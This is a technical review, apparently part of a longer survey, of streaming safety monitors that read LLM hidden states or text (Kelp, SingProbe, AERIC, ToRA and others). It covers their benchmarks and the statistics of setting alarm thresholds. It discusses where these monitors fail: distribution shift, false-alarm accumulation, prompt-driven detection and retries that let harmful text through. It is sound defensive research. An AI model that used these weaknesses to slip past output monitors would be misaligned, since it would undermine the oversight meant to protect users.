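Because its training data label only whole answers, Kelp treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the answer's label. For the tokens in between, it penalizes any change in the score and separately penalizes any fall. The score should therefore start low and, in a harmful answer, rise once and stay high.

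These rules don't specify where in an answer Kelp's score should rise. If a score climbs from 0 to 1 without falling, its changes add up to 1 whether it climbs at token 20 or token 380, so the penalty is the same either way. The rule for the first ten tokens can also be wrong. If an answer opened with "To treat the child's fever, give four adult tablets every hour", training would treat most of that sentence as harmless.

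### StreamGuardBench

Most safety datasets contain answers from a mixture of models, so a probe tested on them reads the states its model computes for text that another model wrote. Li, Wu and colleagues avoided this in StreamGuardBench by having each protected model write its own answers. The benchmark contains 268,000 prompt-answer pairs from nine models. The paper gives the number as ten, but one model appears in both the text group and the image group. Two of the four prompt collections, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, combine text with images. Kimi-K2, a large general-purpose model, labelled most of the answers.

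The table shows F1 when a single flagged token is enough to reject an answer. DSA is another detector that reads hidden states, and RoBERTa is a small, older language model that reads only text.

| Detector | WildGuard | S-Eval | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 83.3 | 92.5 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 84.1 |
| RoBERTa | 76.6 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| DSA (better version) | 49.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 68.5 |
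| ShieldHead | 33.1 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 62.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.61% is Kelp's percentage-point lead over DSA. Kelp leads RoBERTa, which doesn't read the chat model's states, by only about four points.

DSA and ShieldHead also have suspiciously similar scores on the two image collections. A detector that flagged every answer would score 71.0 if 55% of the answers were harmful, and 74.6 if about 59.5% were. The most likely explanation is that both flagged nearly every answer. Neither was trained in a way that suits a rule that rejects an answer for one bad token, so much of Kelp's lead over them may come from learning to flag less often.

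Kelp needs both its memory and its training rules to work well. On WildGuard, a simple probe scored 49.8. Adding only the memory raised the score to 50.9, adding only the training rules lowered it to 41.2, and adding both raised it to 83.3.

In a separate test on WildGuard prompts, Li, Wu and colleagues replaced every answer that Kelp flagged with a standard refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a general helpfulness score fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of the generation time.

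None of these figures shows how early Kelp raises its alarm, because StreamGuardBench has one label per answer and no onsets.

### A benchmark with harmless openings

The Sing Team's benchmark, SingStreamBench, does mark the onset. It has 210 manually checked examples, plus a larger set of 2,428. To stop detectors from succeeding by reacting to the prompt or the first few words, the team added:

- safe refusals of unsafe questions
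- safe openings with safe endings
- unsafe answers with harmless background or a disclaimer in front
- answers to several questions, of which only one is unsafe

Kimi-K2.6, a later version of the model that labelled StreamGuardBench, then marked the onsets sentence by sentence.

The team also retrained several detectors on the same chat model, Ling-3.0-flash, with the same data and architecture, changing only the training method. The table averages results on both versions of SingStreamBench and on FineHarm. Each figure is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful answer, or token, higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

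| Training method | Whole answers | Individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every token | 97.4% | 92.3% |
| Kelp's training rules | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| Anthropic's weighted loss | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| SingProbe | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict (not retrained) | 96.4% | 88.9% |

Kelp's rules were the best at deciding whether an answer is harmful but the worst of the four retrained methods at locating the harm. This is consistent with Kelp's training, which never indicates where the score should rise. The comparison doesn't fully test Kelp, because the shared architecture replaced its memory.

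SingProbe and Anthropic's loss function perform almost equally well. Both put more weight on high-scoring tokens, but SingProbe starts with nearly equal weights and shifts them gradually as its scores become more distinct. This keeps random early mistakes from dominating training.

SingProbe outperformed Qwen3Guard-Stream only on the SingProbe team's own benchmark. On that benchmark's 210 checked examples, SingProbe ranked tokens correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On FineHarm, both scored 95.5%.

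### AERIC: warning before implicit harm becomes explicit

*AERIC* (2026) presents a detector for implicit harm, which depends more on the conversation than on the words. For example, if someone with diabetes asks whether they still need insulin, the model might reply, "You know your body best, and it's brave to trust it." A filter would not flag any phrase in that sentence, but the answer may be about to encourage something dangerous.

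AERIC reads one layer of the chat model and computes three scores at each token. The hazard score $f_t$ estimates whether harm is about to begin. In training, its target is 1 if

$$0 \le o - t \le 16$$

where $o$ is the position of the onset in a FineHarm answer and $t$ is the current position. AERIC therefore tries to raise the alarm up to 16 tokens ahead, or 0.8 seconds at 20 tokens a second. Taken literally, the formula also sets the target back to 0 once the harm has begun.

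The support score $c_t$ estimates whether the answer gives safe and appropriate help. A higher score makes an alarm less likely, because a good answer to someone in distress can use the same emotional language as a bad one.

The residual score $r_t$ learns from safe and unsafe continuations of the same prompt. AERIC subtracts a summary of the prompt, $p$, from the hidden state $h_t$ and applies learned weights $w$. Training pushes the unsafe continuation's score above the safe one's. But the score is linear, so the prompt disappears from that comparison:

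$$w \cdot (h^{\text{unsafe}} - p) - w \cdot (h^{\text{safe}} - p) = w \cdot (h^{\text{unsafe}} - h^{\text{safe}})$$

At inference time, subtracting $p$ only shifts the score by the same amount at every token of an answer. The method learns a useful general difference between safe and unsafe continuations, but it conditions on the prompt less than its description suggests.

AERIC combines the three scores and smooths the result:

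$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

It raises an alarm when $m_t$ reaches a threshold. The three scores have 387 trainable parameters in total. Monitoring added 2.3% to the generation time of Qwen3-8B, compared with 79.4% for running the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream alongside it.

On DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 dialogue examples, AERIC ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On 550 examples of harmful and harmless advice, AERIC scored 85.8% and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 82.2%. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so AERIC's lead is modest at best.

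These tests use AERIC's score at the end of the finished answer, so they measure detection on complete answers and don't show whether AERIC warns early. The hazard score alone reached only 68.7% on the advice examples, and adding the support score raised this to 84.3%. The hazard score may do worse alone partly because it is trained to detect approaching harm, and in a finished answer the harm is already there.

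### A budget of 10% false triggers

The early-warning test uses a different procedure. On FineHarm answers set aside for this purpose, AERIC's developers chose the threshold that caught the most harmful answers within 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of the safe ones. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold chosen this way caught 89.8% of the harmful answers. When the limit on flagged safe answers was 5%, it caught 76.6%.

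The developers then told two chat models not to refuse and gave them harmful requests from the HarmBench and SocialHarmBench collections. The table shows how many of the models' answers each detector flagged.

| Chat model and requests | AERIC, within 8 tokens | AERIC, within 64 | Qwen3Guard-Stream, within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
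| Qwen3-8B, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% |

AERIC's alarms withheld between 24 and 42 tokens per answer on average. The comparison favours AERIC, so the large gap between the detectors may overstate its advantage. AERIC's threshold allowed 10% false alarms on the calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream kept its normal setting, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's false alarm rate on the same data is unknown.

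The test also contains no harmless requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Nobody labelled the answers, so if the chat models refused some requests despite their instructions, flagging those refusals would count as a success.

Most of AERIC's alarms also come very early. In three of the four rows, around nine in ten come within the first eight tokens, before the answer has much content. AERIC is probably reacting mainly to the request and to signs that the model is about to comply. Detecting these could still be valuable, but it is different from following a friendly conversation as it gradually turns dangerous.

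The 10% limit applies to FineHarm answers, not to emotional conversations, where false alarms are likely to be a bigger problem. AERIC describes the score as a risk signal and leaves open whether a product should then stop the answer, ask a question or involve a person.

### ToRA: a second calculation with the same weights

A probe can only use states that the chat model computed for another purpose. ToRA, the detector by Zibakhsh and colleagues, instead adapts part of the model for safety checking while the original model continues generating text.

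It takes advantage of idle hardware. When a computer runs a chat model for one user, it spends most of each step fetching the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units mostly wait. ToRA fetches each weight once and uses it for two calculations, one that writes the answer and one that checks it:

1. The lower half of the model's 28 layers runs once for both.
2. In the upper half, the writing path uses the original weights. The checking path adds a small correction to some of them, so that a layer computes $y = Wx + sB(Ax)$ instead of $y = Wx$.
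3. Both paths look up earlier tokens in the stored computations of the writing path, so the checker needs no growing memory of its own.
4. A small classifier turns the result of the checking path into a safety score.

Here $W$ is the original table of weights and $s$ is a fixed scale. $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers and $B$ expands them again. Together they add only about 1% to the weights the computer has to fetch. The checking path doesn't change the answer.

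Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with SingProbe and the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. The table shows the results on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers at the 5% false alarm limit.

| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers detected | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| First alarm inside the unsafe passage | 75.6% | 77.1% | 61.5% |
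| Median delay | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| False alarms on safe BeaverTails answers | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Added time per token | 3.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

ToRA detects almost as much as the separate moderator but adds only a small fraction as much time. Its speed advantage is smaller than it looks because Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, while ToRA requires only one.

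The comparison with SingProbe is slightly uneven because ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream both exceeded the 5% false-alarm limit on safe answers from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, while SingProbe stayed just below it. Allowing SingProbe as many false alarms as ToRA on those answers would presumably raise its detection rate and narrow the gap.

Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the states of SingProbe's three layers, using ToRA's data. It reached an average F1 of 72.5 on complete answers, compared with 81.5 for ToRA, which is good evidence that adaptation helps in a model this small. Adaptation may matter less in larger models, since SingProbe averaged 87.3 on a similar set of benchmarks with Ling-3.0-flash without changing that model's weights.

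ToRA also learned its timing from a competitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which located an onset in 88.4% of the unsafe training answers. ToRA learned from up to 128 positions before and after each onset. In the other unsafe answers, only the last token was labeled "unsafe". In a single trial without those onsets, ToRA detected 85.0% of unsafe answers, but its median delay was 25 tokens. The onset labels therefore made ToRA faster but did not increase the share of unsafe answers it detected.

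### A reversal on SingStreamBench

On the 210 examples of SingStreamBench, the order changes. SingProbe ranked whole answers correctly 98.6% of the time, Qwen3Guard-Stream 94.5% and ToRA 92.8%.

Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model marked SingStreamBench's onsets and annotated SingProbe's training data. SingProbe may have learned how that model labels harm. This concern is fair but doesn't fully explain the result, because ranking whole answers relies on labels for complete answers rather than on the onsets. The Sing Team accepted those labels only if three different models gave the same one, and people then checked the 210 examples by hand.

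The same concern applies to the other test. ToRA learned its onsets from Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the 813 answers come from the team that built Qwen3Guard-Stream. Each detector does better on the test that is closer to its training.

The difference could also be real. SingStreamBench deliberately includes refusals and long harmless openings, which the 813 answers mostly lack, so a detector that relies on the prompt would do worse on SingStreamBench. A benchmark that has harmless openings and was labelled by someone outside both teams would help settle this.

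### Other ways to simplify a probe

Anyone building a probe has to decide where its labels come from and which layers it reads. *NExT-Guard* avoids token labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a few active features out of a very large number. Its developers compared features in safe and unsafe texts and kept the 32 or so that best separated them. For feature $j$, the measure is

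$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the feature's average strength and each $\sigma$ its spread. During generation, NExT-Guard adds up the active features, weighted by $s_j$, and stops the answer if the total is too high.

Its average F1 on three sets of answers was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming moderator. Nearly all of this lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no competitor reached 64. On the other two datasets, it averaged 82.1, below the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream at 83.7. The main version reads the states of a separate moderator, Qwen3Guard-Gen, so it loses the computational saving that makes probes attractive. A version that read the states of the ordinary Qwen3-8B model scored between 80 and 85.

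*Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026), by contrast, uses a plain probe on a single middle layer. The probe reproduced most of a strong moderator's decisions in under a millisecond per token. The paper presents it as a lightweight substitute for that moderator, with some loss of accuracy.

*ADTGuard* (2026) proposes choosing the layers separately for each prefix, because the depth at which a model represents danger varies. The gain may be small if the fixed layers are well chosen. When the Sing Team reduced SingProbe from three layers to the last one alone, its ability to rank streamed answers fell only from 98.2% to 97.7%. But a bad choice can hurt performance substantially, as NExT-Guard's F1 was about 20 points lower with layer 9 than with layer 18.

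Probes can also save work by scoring less often. *PGuard* (2026) describes a probe that can update its memory at every token but compute a score at only some tokens. The probe can then send flagged text to a slower moderator, much as Anthropic's system does.

### Access to the weights and training for each model

A company that builds on a closed model such as Claude usually receives only the text, so only the supplier can run a probe. The company could pass the text through an open model and read that model's states, but it would have to run a second model and would lose any information in the original model's states about the words coming next.

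Hidden states differ in size and meaning between models, so each chat model needs its own probe. The Sing Team has released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models. Training can be quick (Kelp took about an hour on 9,000 examples), but collecting labelled answers from each new model takes more effort.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether Kelp could learn from other models' answers instead of those of the model it monitors. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, while answers from Llama 3.1 worked noticeably worse. Mixing answers from several models narrowed the gap. Kelp still had to be trained on Qwen3-8B's hidden states in every case. Operators should probably also retest a probe after each update to the chat model, since new training can change the hidden states the probe reads.

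ToRA's savings also depend on the hardware. Its checking path needs about 41% more arithmetic, which adds little delay on a computer that serves one person. A data centre that serves many users at once has fewer idle arithmetic units, so the advantage may shrink there, as Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence covers few models. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured ToRA's accuracy only on Qwen3-0.6B, and the AERIC tests used two chat models and one layer of each. The main accuracy tests for both methods used existing answers, so the chat model was reading text instead of generating it.

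The Sing Team tested SingProbe on answers as the chat model wrote them, scoring it against the majority verdict of three other moderators. SingProbe's average F1 was the highest of the four moderators with Ling-3.0-flash, at 64.5, but the lowest with the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, at 47.3. On existing answers, the two versions of SingProbe had been only about two points apart.

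## Setting the alarm threshold for repeated checks

Whether a moderator reads text or hidden states, it scores the answer at every check, and the operator chooses the score that stops the answer. A threshold that suits a single check can stop far too many acceptable answers in a stream, because an acceptable answer has to pass every check and one false alarm ends it.

### How false alarms add up

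Suppose each check wrongly flags acceptable text 0.5% of the time, and the system checks every answer 100 times. If the checks were independent, the share of acceptable answers stopped would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} = 39.4\%$$

Real checks on one answer aren't independent, because consecutive checks read nearly the same text. A helpful answer about overdoses might trigger 20 checks in a row, while an answer about gardening triggers none. The same number of false flags then falls on fewer answers. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the checks depend on each other:

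$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

Here $p$ is the false alarm rate per check, $n$ the number of checks and $R$ the share of acceptable answers with at least one alarm. In the example, $R$ lies between 0.5%, if every check flags the same answers, and 50%, if no answer is flagged more than once. If the checks tend to agree, $R$ is below 39.4%, but $p$ doesn't determine how far below.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a trial's results repeatedly as patients join. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the error rates for two equally good treatments. If researchers test 100 times at the 5% level, they find a "significant" difference at some point in 37% of trials, about seven times the intended 5%. Independent tests would give 99.4%. The actual rate is much lower because each new test reuses all the earlier data, much as a moderator rereads the prefix.

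*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) shows how low the false-alarm rate per token may have to be. It compares monitors that warn when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself with an alarm that flags tokens at random. The random alarm could flag only about one token in 10,000 if it was to interrupt just 5% of healthy answers.

The simplest remedy is to divide the target false-alarm rate by the number of checks, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 100 checks and a 5% target, each check may wrongly flag 0.05% of answers. This keeps false alarms within the target, but it is stricter than necessary when the checks overlap. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried it on an image generator, checking at each of 18 steps whether the model was copying a training image. With a 5% target, their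 two detectors raised false alarms on only about 2% of acceptable images.

### Calibrating on the highest score

A better method looks at whole answers. An acceptable answer causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator only needs to know how high acceptable answers usually go:

1. Collect acceptable answers that played no part in training the moderator.
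2. Run the moderator on each one to the end, with the same checks as in the live system, and record the highest score.
3. Sort the $n$ recorded maxima from smallest to largest. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the one in place

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 1,000 calibration answers and a 5% target, $k$ is 950.95 rounded up to 951, so the threshold is the 951st smallest maximum. An alarm requires a score above this threshold, and 49 of the calibration answers have such a score.

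This works because, if a new acceptable answer is of the same kind as the other 1,000, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. It causes an alarm only in the top 50 places, so the probability is 50/1,001, or 4.995%. Using the 950th maximum instead would give 5.09%, slightly over the target.

This argument doesn't require independent checks or answers of equal length. In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, the method produced false alarm rates of 4.4% and 5.0%, close to the target, and one of the two detectors raised its alarms much earlier than with the Bonferroni correction. For a 5% target, the method needs at least 19 calibration answers, compared with at least 1,999 for a Bonferroni correction over 100 checks.

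Requiring a score strictly above the threshold, not equal to it, matters if scores are coarse and many answers share the same maximum. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, sets the threshold just above the chosen maximum so that ties don't trigger alarms.

The method also works with rules that need several flags. For SCM, which stops after $k$ flagged tokens, the recorded number is each answer's $k$-th highest score. For a rule that needs two flags in a row, the recorded number is the highest value that two neighbouring scores both reach. Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never stop a very short harmful answer, so they combine a two-token rule with a higher threshold at which a single token is enough.

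The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 1,000 calibration answers, the true false alarm rate of any particular threshold usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% needs a higher threshold. Gao gives a rule for setting it, and so does *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a method for stopping AI agents that are heading for a wrong result. With 1,000 answers, both rules set the threshold at the 962nd smallest maximum, which 38 calibration answers exceed. Neither rule can set a threshold with fewer than 59 answers.

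### When new answers differ from the calibration set

The ranking argument depends on new acceptable answers resembling the calibration answers, so that a new one is no more likely than an old one to have a high maximum. A new version of the chat model, a different group of users or a change in answer length can break this assumption.

Gao found that, for monitors of agents that read planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. For the first monitor, chance alone would produce an excess this large less than 0.2% of the time.

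A threshold can also produce fewer false alarms than intended. The thresholds De Negri and colleagues set for a 5% target gave false-alarm rates of 4.5% to 5.6% on new answers from the sources used for calibration, but less than 1% on two other sources. The probes also gave less warning on those two sources. With Llama 3.1, a probe's first alarm came before the repetition in 59% of the cases it caught on the familiar sources and 20% on the new ones. Overly strict thresholds may be part of the reason.

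Even when the average false alarm rate is right, some users can get many more false alarms than others. Anthropic's second set of classifiers barely raised refusals overall but had a much larger effect on chemistry questions. Long answers may also get more false alarms, since De Negri and colleagues' probes flagged more tokens the longer a healthy answer was. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a robotics paper, describes one alternative, a threshold that changes over time to follow the typical scores of successful runs.

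Recalibrating on live traffic can set the threshold too low if the operator uses only answers that the moderator let through, because the highest scores are missing from the new calibration set. A second 5% threshold would then stop 5% of the acceptable answers that used to pass, raising the total share of acceptable answers stopped to 9.75%. To avoid this, the operator could let the model finish a random sample of stopped answers out of the user's sight and add the acceptable ones to the calibration set.

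### A single threshold compared with sequential tests

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether one calibrated threshold can compete with more elaborate statistics. In their formal problem, a model receives a prompt and produces an output in steps $1, \dots, T$, each of which can be a token, a step of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The label $y$ is 1 if the whole output is safe and 0 if it isn't. After each step, a separate model gives a safety score $s_t$, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a threshold $\lambda$. The false alarm risk is

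$$\mathcal{R}(\lambda) = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ for some } t \mid y = 1)$$

They set $\lambda$ in two ways. The first, which they call CRC, comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) and uses the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\lambda)$ is the share of $n$ safe calibration outputs that the monitor flags and $\varepsilon$ is the target. With 1,000 safe outputs and a 5% target, this allows 49 flags, because $(49+1)/1{,}001$ is just under 5%. It is therefore the same calibration as in the worked example with the scale reversed, so that an answer's lowest safety score replaces its highest danger score. The second way, UCB, keeps the risk within the target for all but a small chosen fraction of possible calibration sets. It serves the same purpose as the 962nd-place rule but uses a more cautious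 bound.

The rival method is e-valuator, a sequential test, which means a statistical test designed for evidence that arrives bit by bit. It compares how likely the scores so far would be from an unsafe output and from a safe one:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

If the output is safe, $M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game. On average it doesn't grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality states this for any target $\alpha$:

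$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t \mid y = 1) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any number of checks and needs no calibration set, but only if the two probabilities are exact. E-valuator has to estimate their ratio with a classifier trained for each step. Its "anytime" version still uses the threshold $1/\alpha$. Its "PAC" version records the highest $M_t$ of each safe calibration output and sets the threshold from those, so it also calibrates on maxima, but with a different score.

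Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets of harmful content. One was FineHarm, with scores from the 1.5B version of SCM. The other was Anthropic's red-team conversations, in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Each of these conversations is rated for how well the attack succeeded. "Power" below means recall.

| | FineHarm | Red-team conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | SCM, after each token | Llama Guard, after each turn |
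| False alarms | within the target for all methods | within the target for all methods |
| Power | close to 1 | below 0.8 |
| Method with the highest power | CRC and UCB | e-valuator, PAC version |
| Methods with the shortest delay | CRC and UCB | CRC and UCB |

Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap in power to the scorers, since SCM learned to judge unfinished text and Llama Guard didn't. That probably contributes, but SCM also trained on FineHarm's own training examples and did much worse on other datasets. Llama Guard judged conversations after complete turns, not text cut off mid-sentence. The results still show that good calibration can't make up for a weak score.

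Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the fraction of an output that the monitor reads before a correct alarm. Like SentGuard's MFDS, this measure leaves out missed outputs and so favours monitors that miss the hard cases. This may affect the comparison in their other experiment, on solutions to maths problems, where the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but caught them later. The anytime version also exceeded the 5% and 10% false alarm targets with one of the two models, presumably because of errors in the estimated ratio.

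Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite about speed. On maths problems with a 30% target, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. On a set of general questions with a 40% target, it caught 78% of failures, compared with 36% for a calibrated threshold on the raw scores. But the raw-score threshold raised false alarms on only 12% of successful runs and e-valuator on 31%, so some of the gap arises because the simpler method used less of its allowance. The evidence is mixed, so the single threshold, which needs no extra classifiers, seems the better starting point.

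### When violations are rare

Precision falls sharply when violations are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a moderator that catches 90% of harmful answers with a 5% false alarm rate stops 90 harmful answers and 4,995 acceptable ones in every 100,000, so only 1.8% of the answers it stops are harmful. Catching every harmful answer would raise this only to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

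| False alarm rate | Acceptable answers stopped, per 100,000 answers | Share of stopped answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Computer security teams have long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

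The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives false alarm rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for two chat models, but on easy material, mostly maths, coding and science questions. Ordinary conversations about medicine or crime would probably produce more false alarms. A low target also requires more calibration data. At 0.1%, 1,000 answers are barely enough, and the threshold is the highest score that any of them reached. A single harmful answer mislabelled as acceptable could then set the threshold, whereas at 5% it would move the threshold by at most one place in the ranking of the answers' maximum scores.

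At a 5% false alarm rate, stopping on every alarm cuts off about 55 acceptable answers for each harmful one. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If they were independent, 40% of harmless conversations with ten answers would have at least one interruption. An operator might accept this for a narrow danger such as weapons instructions, but would be unlikely to accept it for general chat.

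Escalating to a second check, as Anthropic's two-stage system does, makes a sensitive first threshold much more practical. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the harmful answers it receives and 2% of the acceptable ones. The system then stops about 86 harmful and 100 acceptable answers, so 46% of its stops are correct, and the second check processes only about 5% of the traffic. The 2% may be optimistic, because acceptable answers that the first check wrongly flagged are likely to be harder than average to classify. At one minute per alarm, human reviewers would spend 85 hours on 5,085 alarms to find 90 harmful answers, which is too slow for users waiting for a response.

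Harmful answers that the first check misses never reach the second, so it may make sense to calibrate the first check on harmful answers and limit the share it misses. Schirmer and colleagues did this for maths problems. Misses stayed within the target, but the false alarm rate was high at strict targets. This is easier to accept if an alarm only leads to another check.

If the system regenerates the answer after an alarm, most false alarms cause only a short wait, but every retry gives harmful text another chance to get through. If a request produced a harmful answer every time and the moderator independently caught 90% of them, one retry would raise the chance of a miss from 10% to 19%, and five retries would raise it to 47%. The real figures are probably lower, since some retries will be harmless and a moderator that catches one harmful version will often catch the next. Still, an operator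 should limit the number of retries and measure misses per request, not per attempt.
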